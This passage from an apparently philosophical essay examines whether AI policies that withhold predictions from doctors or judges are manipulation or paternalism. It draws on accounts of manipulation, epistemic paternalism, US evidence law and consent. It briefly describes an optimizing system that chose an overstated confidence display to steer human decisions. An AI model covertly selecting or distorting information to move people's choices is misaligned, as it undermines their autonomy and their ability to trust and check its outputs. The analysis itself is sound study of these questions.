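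The other two features separate the cases more clearly. BigFarm keeps the entire gain from the new information, whereas a policy that reduces misdiagnoses benefits patients and serves the doctor's own purpose. According to the paper, exploitation is also worse within a continuing relationship of domination, which might apply to a hospital that makes its staff use the system every day. If the hospital changed the policy's goal from accuracy to ordering fewer expensive tests, the case would resemble BigFarm much more closely.

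### Informing and directional influence

An honest goal may still not be enough for a system that appears only to inform people. Brown (2025), in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, distinguishes informing from persuading. Both involve selection, since nobody can pass on everything. Someone who informs selects what she thinks the recipient would find relevant, given his values, and tries to give him a full and accurate understanding. A persuader selects reasons in order to produce a particular belief, decision or action.

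Brown discusses a doctor who tells a patient all about the benefits of assistive technology and says little about its drawbacks. A leaflet can have the same effect by saying that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first figure is relative to the patient's existing risk and the second is absolute, so the benefit looks larger than it is. Brown objects especially when such persuasion looks like neutral information, whereas a campaign that shames drunk drivers at least makes its purpose obvious.

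An accuracy policy doesn't fit neatly into either category. It selects advice by its predicted effect on the decision, not by what the doctor would consider relevant, so it does not inform her in Brown's sense. It reflects her understanding of the patient only through her final answer. But unlike the enthusiast for assistive technology, the policy doesn't favor the same conclusion for every patient. Brown holds that when expectations are unclear, communicators should meet the expectation of balance. A panel that looks like an ordinary clinical readout would fail that standard if nobody had explained how the system chooses what to show.

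### Tarsney's test

Tarsney defines manipulation by its effect. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, in which she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think. The definition doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions, partly because an AI system's intentions are so hard to establish. It doesn't require secrecy either, since an advertisement can manipulate people who know it is an advertisement.

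The test can count withholding advice as manipulation even when withholding it makes the decision-maker more accurate. The clinician discussed earlier is 80% accurate unaided and 76% accurate when she sees the AI's advice. Under semi-ideal conditions, she would have the complete records, the AI's predictions, its track record on similar patients and plenty of time. If she would then make nearly ideal use of the advice, her unaided diagnoses are probably closer than her advised ones to those she would endorse, and withholding the advice is not manipulative. But semi-ideal conditions do not guarantee good reasoning. If she would still misuse the predictions, she might endorse the same mistakes that the advice normally leads her to make, in which case withholding it would count as manipulation.

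Tarsney seems prepared to accept this sort of consequence. One of the paper's examples is an AI that conceals evidence of vaccine side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney rejects such paternalism because it would let developers or regulators decide what other people ought to believe. An advice policy that learns from recorded diagnoses is also optimized for correct answers, whether or not the doctor would endorse them. Tarsney prefers to have separate AI systems add context to misleading statements. For the doctor, this could mean showing the prediction with a note on how doctors tend to misuse it.

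### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues examine four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but do not settle on a single definition. The clinician's case raises a difficulty with each feature.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so improves its score in training. A policy that minimizes human error has this incentive by design, because it can reduce the error only by changing what the human decides. But software that chooses math exercises to help a student learn has the same incentive, and the student may have asked for that influence.

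Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect its objective. They do not mean that it has a mind. A policy based on the value of showing fits this definition closely, because it chooses what to show by the predicted effect on the clinician's decision. Noti and Chen's policy fits less clearly, because it does not predict how the person will react.

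They think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are not being manipulated, while those who know about it and do not assent are being coerced. By that standard, a hospital that announced a compulsory advice policy would be coercing any doctor who objected. This seems too strong, since the doctor could still make whatever diagnosis she liked.

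Whether withholding the advice does harm depends on whether we compare the total number of errors or the outcomes for individual patients. Per thousand cases, withholding it reduces wrong diagnoses by 40 overall, but 60 patients receive a wrong diagnosis that the advice would have prevented. The clinician may also lose some autonomy even if her patients benefit, and whether to count that as harm is a question of values.

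### Why the accounts disagree about the clinician

The table applies several of these accounts to the decision to withhold the advice from her.

| Account | If the policy is secret | If the hospital discloses it clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Trickery | Manipulation if the empty panel misleads her | Not manipulation |
| Pressure | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
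| Breakey | Manipulation if the policy aims at a diagnosis | Not rational manipulation, but possibly still wrong |
| Brown | Influence that passes for information | Open influence, but still not informing |
| Tarsney | Depends on what she would endorse | Depends on what she would endorse |

The clinician makes 40 fewer wrong diagnoses because the system hid evidence from her when it expected her to make a mistake. That looks bad if manipulation depends on how she reaches a decision, but good if it depends on the result.

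Someone who judges by results can reply that the clinician's reasoning was going wrong when she received the advice, so the policy protects her reasoning. On Renzo's account, a manipulator tries to make people fall short, but this policy helps the clinician fall short less often. Tarsney also considers "bypassing" deliberation too broad a test for manipulation, because a person might skip deliberation by following an adviser who deserves her trust.

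Defenders of the process can answer that being right is not all that matters. Renzo holds that manipulating people for their own benefit still imposes an end on them instead of leaving them free to choose. Defenders can also question the result, since the 40 diagnoses are an estimate and Breakey warns that people who interfere with others' beliefs tend to overrate their own judgment. A clinician has some chance of noticing a bad prediction if the system shows it to her, but she can't check a useful one that it wrongly withholds.

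The argument about process is strongest when the policy is secret. Once doctors understand the policy, the remaining objection is mostly that someone else is deciding what they can handle, which is more a complaint about paternalism than about manipulation.

### Intent in a system that only optimizes

Several accounts require the manipulator to act intentionally, which makes them hard to apply when software makes the selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests many versions of an interface and keeps those that increase a target behavior. It could produce a design that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers would say that such systems manipulate only in a loose sense. Klenk instead defines manipulation as influencing people without regard to whether the method reveals reasons to them. Another option is to hold designers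 responsible if they did not take enough care to prevent manipulative results.

Intent is fairly easy to find behind a policy that only shows or withholds advice. Its designers meant it to withhold predictions from people who would misuse them, even if they never had a particular doctor or patient in mind.

It is harder to find when a system searches many presentations for the one with the lowest human error, rs(x). That formula has no term for how a presentation works. A clear explanation and an exaggerated confidence figure get the same score if they lead to the same number of errors. Klenk's definition fits this well, because the indifference is part of the system's goal. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou searched for the best confidence display in this way and arrived at one that overstated confidence.

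Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional under US law but not under UK law. The American rule would be hard to apply to an advice system that found a misleading display by itself, since no person chose that display.

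## The case that withholding advice from experts is paternalism

A doctor who knows that her hospital withholds some predictions may accept that nobody has deceived her and still call the policy paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism by three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because it believes this will be good for them. A helmet law meets all three when it applies to a motorcyclist who would rather ride without one.

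### Whether the definition fits

On this account, withholding information is a clear case of interference if the person has a right to it. By contrast, a father who doubts one child's financial sense may leave the money to another child to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anything. Similarly, a hospital that never buys an AI system does not interfere with its doctors. But a doctor who must answer for a diagnosis has a much stronger claim to see a prediction that a system has already made about her patient. Two people who agree on the facts about an advice policy could still disagree about whether it interferes with her if they disagree about what the hospital owes her.

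The consent condition is easier to apply. A hospital meets it by turning on an advice policy without asking its doctors, even if it tells them afterward, since knowing about a policy is different from agreeing to it.

Withholding a prediction from a doctor is hard to call paternalism, because the hospital does it so that the patient gets the right diagnosis, and paternalism is supposed to benefit the person interfered with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does allow for "impure" paternalism, which restricts one group to protect another, as when a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. That ban counts as paternalism because smokers accept the risk, whereas a ban on air pollution doesn't, because the people who breathe the air never agreed to the harm. Patients don't usually agree to a higher risk of misdiagnosis, so withholding predictions is closer to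 the pollution ban. It would be paternalistic if a patient understood the risk and still wanted his doctor to see every prediction, and the hospital refused for his own good.

Writers on AI ethics often have in mind people who use AI for their own purposes, whereas a doctor reading a scan is working on someone else's behalf. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, list unjustified paternalism among the ways AI assistance can go wrong, but they judge assistance by whether it advances the user's own life plans. Their examples include an older person who relies on a virtual assistant for shopping.

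### What remains of the objection

Even if the doctor is wrong to call the policy paternalistic, she may still have a grievance, partly about respect. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, describes an approach that defines paternalism by its motive, distrust of another person's ability to choose well for themselves. A reliance model quantifies a similar distrust when it predicts that a clinician will do worse with more evidence. Begon also gives the reply that everyone reasons badly sometimes, so the distrust need not be an insult. If the prediction about the clinician is accurate, it is hard to see why acting on it for her patients' sake demeans her. Assuming without checking that doctors can't handle probabilities would be more insulting.

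A judge might object that a policy of hiding risk scores to change her bail rulings usurps her authority. The law gives those decisions to her, and the policy hands part of them to whoever chose its goal. This is a problem even if she uses risk scores badly, but it is a different problem from ordinary paternalism. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, traces the anti-paternalist's position to personal sovereignty, a person's right to make the decisions that mainly affect her own interests. A bail ruling mainly affects the defendant, so the judge's claim to decide comes from her office, to which a legislature could attach conditions but a software supplier could not.

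### Epistemic paternalism

A doctor could also complain that the hospital has interfered with how she gathers evidence and what she concludes from it. Philosophers call such interference epistemic paternalism when the aim is to improve her beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991, and his central example was evidence that courts keep from juries.

In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson starts from a narrow definition of epistemic paternalism, based on Goldman's, as withholding evidence from people without their consent to make them more likely to believe the truth. Jackson then widens the definition to include goals other than true belief, since understanding and justified belief could matter too. The wider definition also covers interfering with an inquiry without withholding anything, such as telling a patient something she would rather not know or choosing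 the order in which she reads about her treatment options. Withholding a prediction fits the narrow definition if the aim is true belief, but adjusting the confidence a system displays fits only the wider one.

The wider definition risks covering too much, because anyone who writes a book changes its readers' inquiries. Jackson therefore suggests that the interference must be intentional and significant, but admits that "significant" is still vague. A talkative neighbor who volunteers a fact barely interferes, while lying and brainwashing are extreme cases. Sharing some facts and purposely leaving out others falls between these, and an advice policy presumably does too.

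Jackson also requires that the person did not consent, whereas the definition Bullock uses requires only that no one consulted them. If a hospital consults its doctors about an advice policy and introduces it despite their opposition, it still seems to be treating them paternalistically.

The motive is a harder problem. Jackson doubts that a judge who keeps evidence from a jury does so mainly to improve the jurors' beliefs. The judge wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed, and would care less about true beliefs if false ones served that end better. The value of showing also puts decisions ahead of beliefs, because it counts wrong decisions. A doctor who chooses the right treatment for a mistaken reason scores better than one who understands the case and chooses wrongly. If epistemic paternalism must aim only at better beliefs, an advice policy doesn't qualify, and little outside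 the teaching of abstract subjects does.

Bullock argues that epistemic paternalism has no workable justification of its own. If better beliefs are valuable because they make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and its supporters must also accept giving people false beliefs when that does them good, as placebos sometimes do. If better beliefs are valuable for their own sake, that value seems too weak to outweigh personal sovereignty. For example, it would be wrong to play physics lectures to a sleeping person so that she learned quantum mechanics, even if it worked.

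A hospital can avoid much of this dilemma because the benefit goes to patients and the diagnosis is not a private matter for the doctor. It can defend withholding advice on the grounds that it reduces misdiagnoses, without a theory about the value of true belief. But Bullock's point about false beliefs still applies. If reducing misdiagnoses is all that matters, the hospital would also be justified in showing the doctor an inflated confidence figure whenever that improves her decisions. Anyone who wants to allow withholding advice but not giving false figures needs a further principle, such as honesty toward colleagues, which might also rule out some withholding.

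### What a policy cannot take into account

The strongest case against withholding advice depends more on what the doctor knows than on these definitions. The system estimates the value of showing a prediction by averaging over cases that look the same in the record, but she may be able to tell them apart. The clinician in the earlier example is right in 80% of a class of cases alone and 76% with advice. Suppose that in a fifth of these cases she notices in the examination room that the patient is short of breath. The prediction would raise her accuracy from 60% to 80% with those patients and lower it from 85% to 75% with the others. A policy based on the average loss of 4 points would withhold the prediction in all of these cases, including the fifth in which it would help her.

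The doctor's private information from examining her patient does not make the estimate wrong. If the doctors in the training data also examined their patients, their results already include any benefit from that, and on average they still did worse with the advice. But she can use her information to better choose when to use the advice.

A doctor may also want the prediction for something other than the diagnosis. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines hiding an unreliable book about the Vietnam War from a library visitor who wants to learn about the war. Hiding it might help her do that, but people's interests change as they read, and the book could have been a good introduction to a related topic. A doctor could similarly use a surprisingly high risk score to find an error in the record or to decide how soon to see the patient again.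 Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, uses the term epistemic spillovers for the side effects of interfering with someone's reasoning. Because evidence interacts with everything else a person knows, interfering with her reasoning on one question can distort it on others.

Training a policy only on diagnoses leaves those losses out. Still, Simpson accepts controlling information in narrow fact-finding, where someone has fixed the question in advance. The paternalism argument is therefore weaker for a yes-or-no reading of a scan than for a patient's care over several months.

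Doctors also differ in how well they use advice. According to Simpson, the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who has written the most comprehensive defense of epistemic paternalism, allows it only when everyone interfered with is likely to benefit. A policy of withholding advice based on the average doctor's response fails this test whenever some doctors would have used the advice well. The hospital can answer that patients matter more than doctors and benefit overall. But patients whose doctors would have used the advice well then get worse care because of how other doctors behave. Modeling each doctor separately would reduce the problem, but it requires many recorded decisions from each one, and a doctor may find a poor personal score more insulting than a general rule.

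Breakey points out that a doctor cannot learn to use advice she never sees. Withholding a type of advice also keeps the hospital from learning about her, because it collects no new decisions made with that advice. Its estimate of her error therefore stays the same even if she improves. The hospital could check by showing her the advice in a few randomly chosen cases, though it would expect those patients to do somewhat worse on average.

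People can also learn from not being shown an answer. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, describes a professor who doesn't tell a student that mathematicians have already solved a famous problem, so that the student will develop his skills by working on it. A doctor who isn't shown the AI's advice may likewise keep her diagnostic skills sharper, but she gets no practice at weighing that advice. Seeing it would also teach her little if she never found out which patients were ill.

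Simpson concludes that anyone who wants to help with a person's inquiry should generally consult her. A chess coach knows more than a trainee about what the trainee needs to study, but the trainee may know better what she can take in that day. Simpson's conclusion is about what works, and Simpson grants that help without consultation sometimes succeeds. Noti and Chen's policy improved people's predictions without asking them how they wanted to be helped, though they had a fixed task and no other use for the estimates.

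### Blind spots and protocols

Consulting someone achieves little when she cannot see her own mistakes. Croce describes Jerry, a recruiter with a bias against women, whose colleague gives him anonymized CVs. Jerry is unaware of the bias and would be reluctant to admit it, so Croce questions whether he is competent to decide how to do this part of his work. A doctor who relies too much on an AI may be just as unaware that she is doing so.

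But Jerry's colleague removes details irrelevant to who deserves the job, whereas an advice policy removes relevant evidence. The argument also applies too widely. Begon points out that everyone sometimes falls short of fully voluntary choice and would not want interference every time. The people who design advice policies have blind spots too.

Professionals already accept limits on what they see. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Bernal and Axtell (2020) mention scientists in blinded experiments and jurors, who agree to go without certain information because they admit it could bias them or others in the same role. But a blinding protocol usually hides the same kind of information throughout a study, and the scientist knows what is missing. A doctor facing an empty panel may not know whether anything is missing, and the panel is empty because of a prediction about how she would react.

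An example from Simpson is closer to ordinary advice. A lecturer suspects that a student paid someone to write an essay and asks a colleague to assess the evidence. He leaves out the student's defensive reaction because it is easy to misread. This seems reasonable, but the lecturer makes the decision and still has all the evidence, whereas under an advice policy the decision-maker sees less.

### A button that reveals the advice

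A hospital could remove much of the interference by adding a button that reveals withheld advice. The doctor might see on the panel that a prediction exists, that doctors have tended to do worse with such predictions in similar cases, and that she can view it. Withholding then works as a nudge, since she can still see everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a nudge must not attach significant costs to any option.

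Jackson finds it hard to see how epistemic paternalism could be morally justified, but makes an exception for nudges because information has to come in some order. That reasoning applies to the choice between showing a prediction until the doctor closes it and hiding it until she asks, but it doesn't justify hiding a prediction completely when the screen had room for it.

The button answers several of the objections. A doctor who notices that her patient is short of breath can ask for the prediction, and so can one who wants it for another purpose or knows that she uses such advice well. Whether the hospital keeps the benefit of withholding depends on when doctors press it. For the clinician above, the results would be:

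| When she reveals the prediction | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| Always | 76% |
| In a random half of cases | 78% |
| Only when the patient is short of breath | 84% |
| Only when the patient is not | 72% |

The button therefore improves her diagnoses only if she can tell when the advice will help her. The experiments on overriding AI suggest that people are not very good at judging this. She could also press it almost every time, out of curiosity or fear of blame, and would then see nearly as much advice as if it were always shown.

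The button also stops being a nudge if pressing it has consequences for the doctor. A hospital that recorded every press, and asked doctors to justify it whenever the diagnosis turned out wrong, would discourage them from looking without forbidding it. The notice itself also hints at what the advice is. If doctors mostly make mistakes when the AI contradicts the obvious diagnosis, a careful doctor who reads the notice will guess that the AI has contradicted it here.

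## The case from courtrooms, where evidence is withheld by rule

Judges in the United States regularly keep relevant evidence from jurors who would probably misuse it. This is what the doctor objects to, yet few people think it wrongs the jurors. If the practice makes verdicts more accurate, a hospital could defend its advice policy as the same practice in a new setting.

Goldman's 1991 argument for epistemic paternalism builds on this practice. Most philosophers accept that a person should base her beliefs on all the evidence she has. Goldman thinks this does not imply, as it seems to, that anyone who controls what she sees has a duty to give her all the relevant evidence they can easily supply. Judges violate this supposed duty whenever they keep a criminal record from a jury. If jurors reach the truth more often as a result, then even someone who cares only about truth should sometimes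 show people less evidence.

According to *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Goldman defines epistemic paternalism as occurring when someone who controls communication substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to improve the audience's beliefs. Goldman did not defend every case. Legitimacy also depends on the status and power of whoever controls the information, how far that control extends, and what rights the audience has. How much the courtroom example supports an advice policy therefore depends on how evidence rules work in practice.

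### What judges keep from jurors

The *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) make relevant evidence admissible in US federal courts unless some law or rule excludes it. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweigh its probative value, which is roughly how much it helps to prove a fact.

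This resembles how Amin and colleagues weigh the gain from advice against the penalty for misusing it, but a judge applying Rule 403 leans toward admitting the evidence. If a prediction has a gain of 5 points and a penalty of 5.1, a policy based on the value of showing would withhold it, whereas a judge would admit evidence that evenly balanced. A hospital could copy this presumption by withholding advice only when V(x) is below, say, −3 points. The system would still withhold the clinician's advice, which has a value of −4 points, but it would show predictions that seem only slightly harmful. The margin would also protect against small errors in the estimate.

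The threshold depends on the kind of evidence. When a defendant testifies, the prosecution can generally use a prior felony conviction to attack his honesty only if its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect. If more than ten years have passed since the conviction or his release, its probative value must *substantially* outweigh the prejudice, so the presumption favors exclusion.

Character evidence has a stricter rule. Under Rule 404, a prosecutor cannot use someone's past crimes to argue that he is the sort of person who would commit this one. She can use them for another purpose, such as proving a motive or ruling out an accident, but must normally tell the defense in writing before trial what the purpose is and why the evidence serves it.

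Courts also generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as evidence that it is true. Suppose a neighbor told a police officer that she saw the defendant's car outside a bank. The officer usually can't repeat this to prove that the car was there, because nobody can question the neighbor about how well she saw it. The rule has many exceptions, including one for what patients tell doctors to get a diagnosis.

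Dufraimont (2008), in *Evidence Law and the Jury*, distinguishes rules that exclude evidence to help jurors find the truth from rules that give up some accuracy for another purpose, such as protecting what clients tell their lawyers. Only the first kind supports Goldman's argument.

### Old Chief v. United States

In 1993 police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fight that involved at least one gunshot. Prosecutors charged him with assault, with using a gun in a violent crime, and with possessing a gun after a felony conviction. For the possession charge they had to prove the earlier conviction, which was for an assault that caused serious injury. Old Chief offered to admit that he had a qualifying conviction if the jury was not told what it was for. The prosecutor refused, and the trial judge ruled that he could. The jury saw the record of the earlier conviction and convicted Old Chief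 on every count.

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by five votes to four. The majority agreed that the name of the earlier crime was relevant, but held that a judge applying Rule 403 should also consider what other evidence could prove the same point. Old Chief's admission proved everything the prosecution legitimately needed from the record, so the record added only a risk of prejudice.

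The same reasoning makes it harder to justify withholding advice. If showing a prediction did harm, a hospital that followed the Court would first look for a safer display with most of the same information, such as the findings behind the prediction without the AI's conclusion. It would leave the panel empty only if the alternatives also did harm.

According to the opinion, jurors who are told about a past crime may overestimate the chance that the defendant has offended again, which is the kind of mistake an accuracy policy is meant to prevent. They may also convict him despite their doubts because they think a bad person deserves punishment anyway. Preventing such convictions protects his right to a trial on the present charge. The ban on character evidence could therefore be justified even if it did not make verdicts more accurate, which makes it a less clear example for Goldman.

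Justice O'Connor, who wrote the dissent, thought that an instruction to the jury could limit any harm, since courts presume that jurors follow instructions. The trial judge had given one, telling jurors to consider the conviction only when judging Old Chief's credibility as a witness. But Old Chief had not testified, and the jury could not convict him of possessing a gun after a felony without considering the felony. As the majority pointed out, jurors who took the instruction literally would have acquitted him on that charge. A hospital that shows a risky prediction with a warning also depends on the warning making sense to the reader.

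The majority limited the ruling to convictions that prove a person's legal status. Prosecutors can normally present the events of a crime in full, because jurors who notice a gap in the story "may well wonder what they are being kept from knowing". O'Connor replied that jurors would wonder just as much about an unnamed felony. Both sides made claims about psychology, and *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (Lempert, 2001) uses the case to set out questions for research on real juries.

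### Weak reasoning or selective parties

The traditional explanation for evidence rules is that jurors are amateurs who cannot weigh some kinds of evidence properly. According to Dufraimont, research shows that juries struggle with particular types of evidence, not that they are generally incompetent. Each rule therefore needs its own justification. By the same standard, a hospital would have to show that its doctors misuse a particular kind of prediction, not just raise a general worry about over-reliance.

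If courts exclude evidence because jurors are amateurs, the rules are a poor precedent for withholding advice from judges and doctors. Courts do relax these rules when a judge decides a case alone. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) cites a federal appeals court that called excluding prejudicial evidence in such trials "a useless procedure".

That confidence in judges may be misplaced. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, describe an experiment in which Landsman and Rakos gave judges and jurors versions of a lawsuit over a product. Some read potentially biasing evidence, some read it and learned that it was inadmissible, and others never saw it. Both judges and jurors were more likely to find the defendant liable if they had read the evidence, even when they knew it was inadmissible. The result supports withholding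 some evidence from professionals, although courts don't usually do so.

Bull and Watson explain exclusion without assuming that anyone reasons badly. In their model, a party to a lawsuit chooses whether to present a piece of evidence, and a perfectly rational jury learns from both the evidence and the party's choice to present it. They apply the model to a woman who fell on a theater's carpeted stairs. At trial she presented evidence that two girls had fallen there a few weeks earlier, when the carpet was loose. An appeals court ruled that the jury should not have heard this.

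In Bull and Watson's simplified version, the theater is liable if it learned from an earlier fall that the carpet was loose and failed to repair it. Their assumed probabilities imply a 13% chance of liability before the jury hears about any earlier fall. If every plaintiff who could prove such a fall did so, the chance would rise to 57% once the jury heard about one.

But the plaintiff also has her own impression of the carpet, which she cannot prove. Suppose a loose carpet seems loose to 95% of the people who fall on it, and a firm one to 25%. If only plaintiffs who thought the carpet was loose mention the earlier fall, the chance of liability after hearing about it is 84%. If only those who thought it was firm mention it, the chance is 8%, which is lower than before the jury heard anything. A jury that reasons correctly but is wrong about which plaintiffs mention the fall could conclude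 84% when the right answer is 8%.

Bull and Watson recommend excluding evidence when what jurors might infer from a party's choice could outweigh what the evidence shows by itself. Their standard is based on the worst result that rational people could produce, so it doesn't measure how often real juries are misled this way.

This explanation gives an advice policy much less support. A hospital's AI is not trying to win a lawsuit, and if it showed every prediction, doctors would have nothing to infer from which ones they saw. Selecting predictions creates the uncertainty that Bull and Watson want to remove, because a doctor must consider why she is seeing this one. Understanding the policy would help her work that out. Bull and Watson's model also suggests a milder remedy. They find that courts should sometimes admit two documents only as a pair, and a hospital could likewise show a risky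 prediction only with its track record on similar patients.

### What jurors do with silence

Researchers rarely see how jurors handle information they aren't given, because federal law and most states prohibit recording deliberations. The Arizona Jury Project got permission to videotape 50 civil trials and their deliberations. The American Bar Foundation (2023) reports that 95% of jurors agreed to take part, while lawyers and their clients were somewhat less willing.

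In *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001), Vidmar and Diamond drew on 40 of these deliberations to examine "blindfolding", the practice of keeping jurors ignorant of facts that might influence them improperly. The practice rests on the assumption that jurors won't consider a topic unless someone raises it at trial. Vidmar and Diamond argue that jurors are not blank slates and that not mentioning a topic often fails to keep them from thinking about it. They conclude that blindfolding works in some conditions but that others call for a different approach.

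Courts usually keep insurance and lawyers' fees from jurors, partly to avoid giving people a reason to go without insurance. But a juror who wants to compensate an injured woman fairly will wonder about both. If her insurer has already paid her hospital bills, an award for the same bills may seem to pay her twice. If she has to pay her lawyer out of the award, it may not cover her losses. Diamond and Salerno point out that saying nothing leaves jurors without guidance on how to treat these costs. A column on the legal site JD Supra says that mock jurors bring up forbidden topics quite often, though it notes that academic research on the question is limited.

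Giving reasons seems to work better than only forbidding something. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper ran an experiment with a price-fixing case, where the law triples whatever damages the jury awards. They varied what jurors learned about the tripling. Jurors were more likely to follow the judge's instructions when the instructions came with an explanation.

Withholding information without comment is most likely to work when people have no reason to think about what is missing. Jurors in an assault trial may never wonder whether the defendant has a record, but everyone knows that insurance exists. A doctor who usually sees an AI's prediction is more like a juror wondering about insurance, because when the panel is empty she still knows that there may be a prediction and can guess at it. Juries decide in groups and on different questions, so what clinicians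 infer from an empty panel needs to be tested with clinicians. Still, the jury research suggests that a hospital should explain why a panel is empty.

### Examiners who receive information in stages

Judges also limit what witnesses hear. If a party asks, Rule 615 requires the judge to keep witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify, which makes it harder for them to adjust their accounts to match.

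Some crime laboratories apply a similar idea to forensic examiners. In a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. A colleague withholds facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as whether the suspect has confessed.

Withholding a confession from a forensic examiner protects both her and the jury. If knowing about the confession makes her more inclined to see a match, jurors who hear about the confession and the match will count the confession twice. A doctor can similarly count the same scan twice, once from her own reading and once from an AI's.

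An AI system can easily copy this procedure, as Noti and Chen's system did by asking people for their own estimates first. Having the first estimate also lets someone check later how the advice changed the person's mind. But the analogy supports delaying a prediction more than hiding it, because a sound prediction helps a doctor judge whether her patient is ill, while a confession doesn't help an examiner judge whether two prints match.

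### Evidence rules and advice policies compared

| | Evidence rule | Typical advice policy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Published | A trained model, often with no equivalent in plain words |
| Who excludes | A judge with no stake in the case | Software with a goal that the deployer set or accepted |
| Who can object first | Both sides | Nobody |
| Review | A ruling on the record and a possible appeal | Whatever the deployer provides |
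| Whose reaction matters | That of jurors in general | Doctors in general, or one particular doctor |

A hospital could publish its policy's goal, its threshold and the kinds of advice it withholds. Making the policy as predictable as Rule 404 would be harder. Under that rule, a lawyer can tell fairly clearly when a client's record will stay out, but a doctor would learn almost nothing from reading a model's parameters. A policy made of simple categories would be easier to understand but would probably choose cases less well. Rule 403 is also vague, however, and two judges could apply it differently to the same evidence.

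The public can also take part in making evidence rules. The committees that draft them must normally meet in public and publish their minutes, and the U.S. Courts website posts suggestions from judges, a public defender and the Justice Department. Congress can overrule the drafters, as it did in 1994 when it made defendants' past sexual offenses admissible in sexual-assault cases. Whatever the merits of that change, elected politicians openly decided which errors to risk, while nobody made that choice for Noti and Chen's policy.

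A neutral judge is harder to copy, because hospitals pay for tests and treatment and so have an interest in what doctors decide. An independent committee that includes doctors and patients could set the policy's goal and hear objections before the hospital adopts it, but it could not hold a hearing on every prediction. Patients usually don't know there is a prediction to argue about, whereas a lawyer in court can tell the judge what a piece of evidence would show and argue for admitting it, out of the jury's hearing if necessary. A defendant can also argue for keeping evidence out, as Old Chief did when he asked the judge to exclude his record.

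Courts give fewer written reasons for rulings on evidence than one might expect. The trial judge in Old Chief's case ruled orally in a single sentence, and Rule 103 allows judges to comment on such rulings but doesn't require it. On appeal, the defendant must show that the judge abused their discretion. A hospital could easily keep better records, including each withheld prediction, the two estimated errors and the doctor's final diagnosis. But nobody can appeal without knowing what was withheld. In court, the side that offered the evidence always knows. A hospital would have to tell someone who could act for the patient, such as a second doctor, while there was still time to change the treatment.

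Evidence rules also treat jurors alike. A judge applying Rule 403 considers how a jury might react to a gruesome photograph, but doesn't show it to eleven jurors and hide it from the one most likely to be upset. Wolczynski and colleagues' system, by contrast, chooses advice for an individual expert. A hospital could follow the courts and use one rule for every doctor, though some doctors would lose advice they use well. Courts have little choice but to use one rule, because most jurors serve briefly and leave no record of past decisions to learn from. Doctors make many recorded decisions, so tailoring is possible and may be more accurate, but courts offer no precedent for it.

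Those records also make the effect of withholding evidence easier to test in hospitals than in courts. Courts seldom find out later who was guilty, so it is very hard to test whether a rule like 404 makes verdicts more accurate. A hospital can randomize its advice and compare the diagnoses with later biopsies. Goldman's argument depends on people judging more accurately when they see less evidence, so a hospital that relies on it should run that test.

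## The case that consent makes selective advice acceptable

A hospital can ask its doctors whether they accept an advice policy, whereas courts don't ask jurors whether they accept the rules of evidence. On the consent view, the policy is acceptable if the doctors agree to it knowing that it withholds some predictions, how it chooses which to withhold, and for what goal. A doctor who has agreed is using the software as a tool, much as she might follow a checklist she chose, but the same software is steering her if nobody asked her.

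Consent would answer the earlier objections that selective advice is manipulative and paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people are being manipulated when they know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of paternalism excludes interference that someone has agreed to. But a doctor can agree to a bad policy, so the hospital would still have to show that the policy improves diagnoses.

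### Binding oneself in advance

In many breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. Suppose the second reader chooses not to see the first reader's opinion because she knows it would sway her. She has less information, but she is following her own plan. Philosophers compare such choices to that of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. A doctor who knows she over-relies on AI could turn on selective advice for the same reason.

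The comparison with Ulysses is less helpful if a doctor who agreed to have predictions withheld changes her mind partway through a case. Ulysses told his crew to ignore his pleas because he knew the song would cause them. A doctor who asks for a withheld prediction may be giving in to the habit she wanted to control, or she may have noticed that her patient is short of breath, and the hospital has no good way to tell which.

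The second reader, like participants in other blinding protocols, also knows what she is giving up, but a doctor under an advice policy does not. A placebo trial is a closer parallel. Participants agree to receive either the drug or a placebo without knowing which, so their consent covers the concealment. Trials usually allow doctors to find out which one a participant received in an emergency, and a hospital could make the same exception.

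### What informed consent requires

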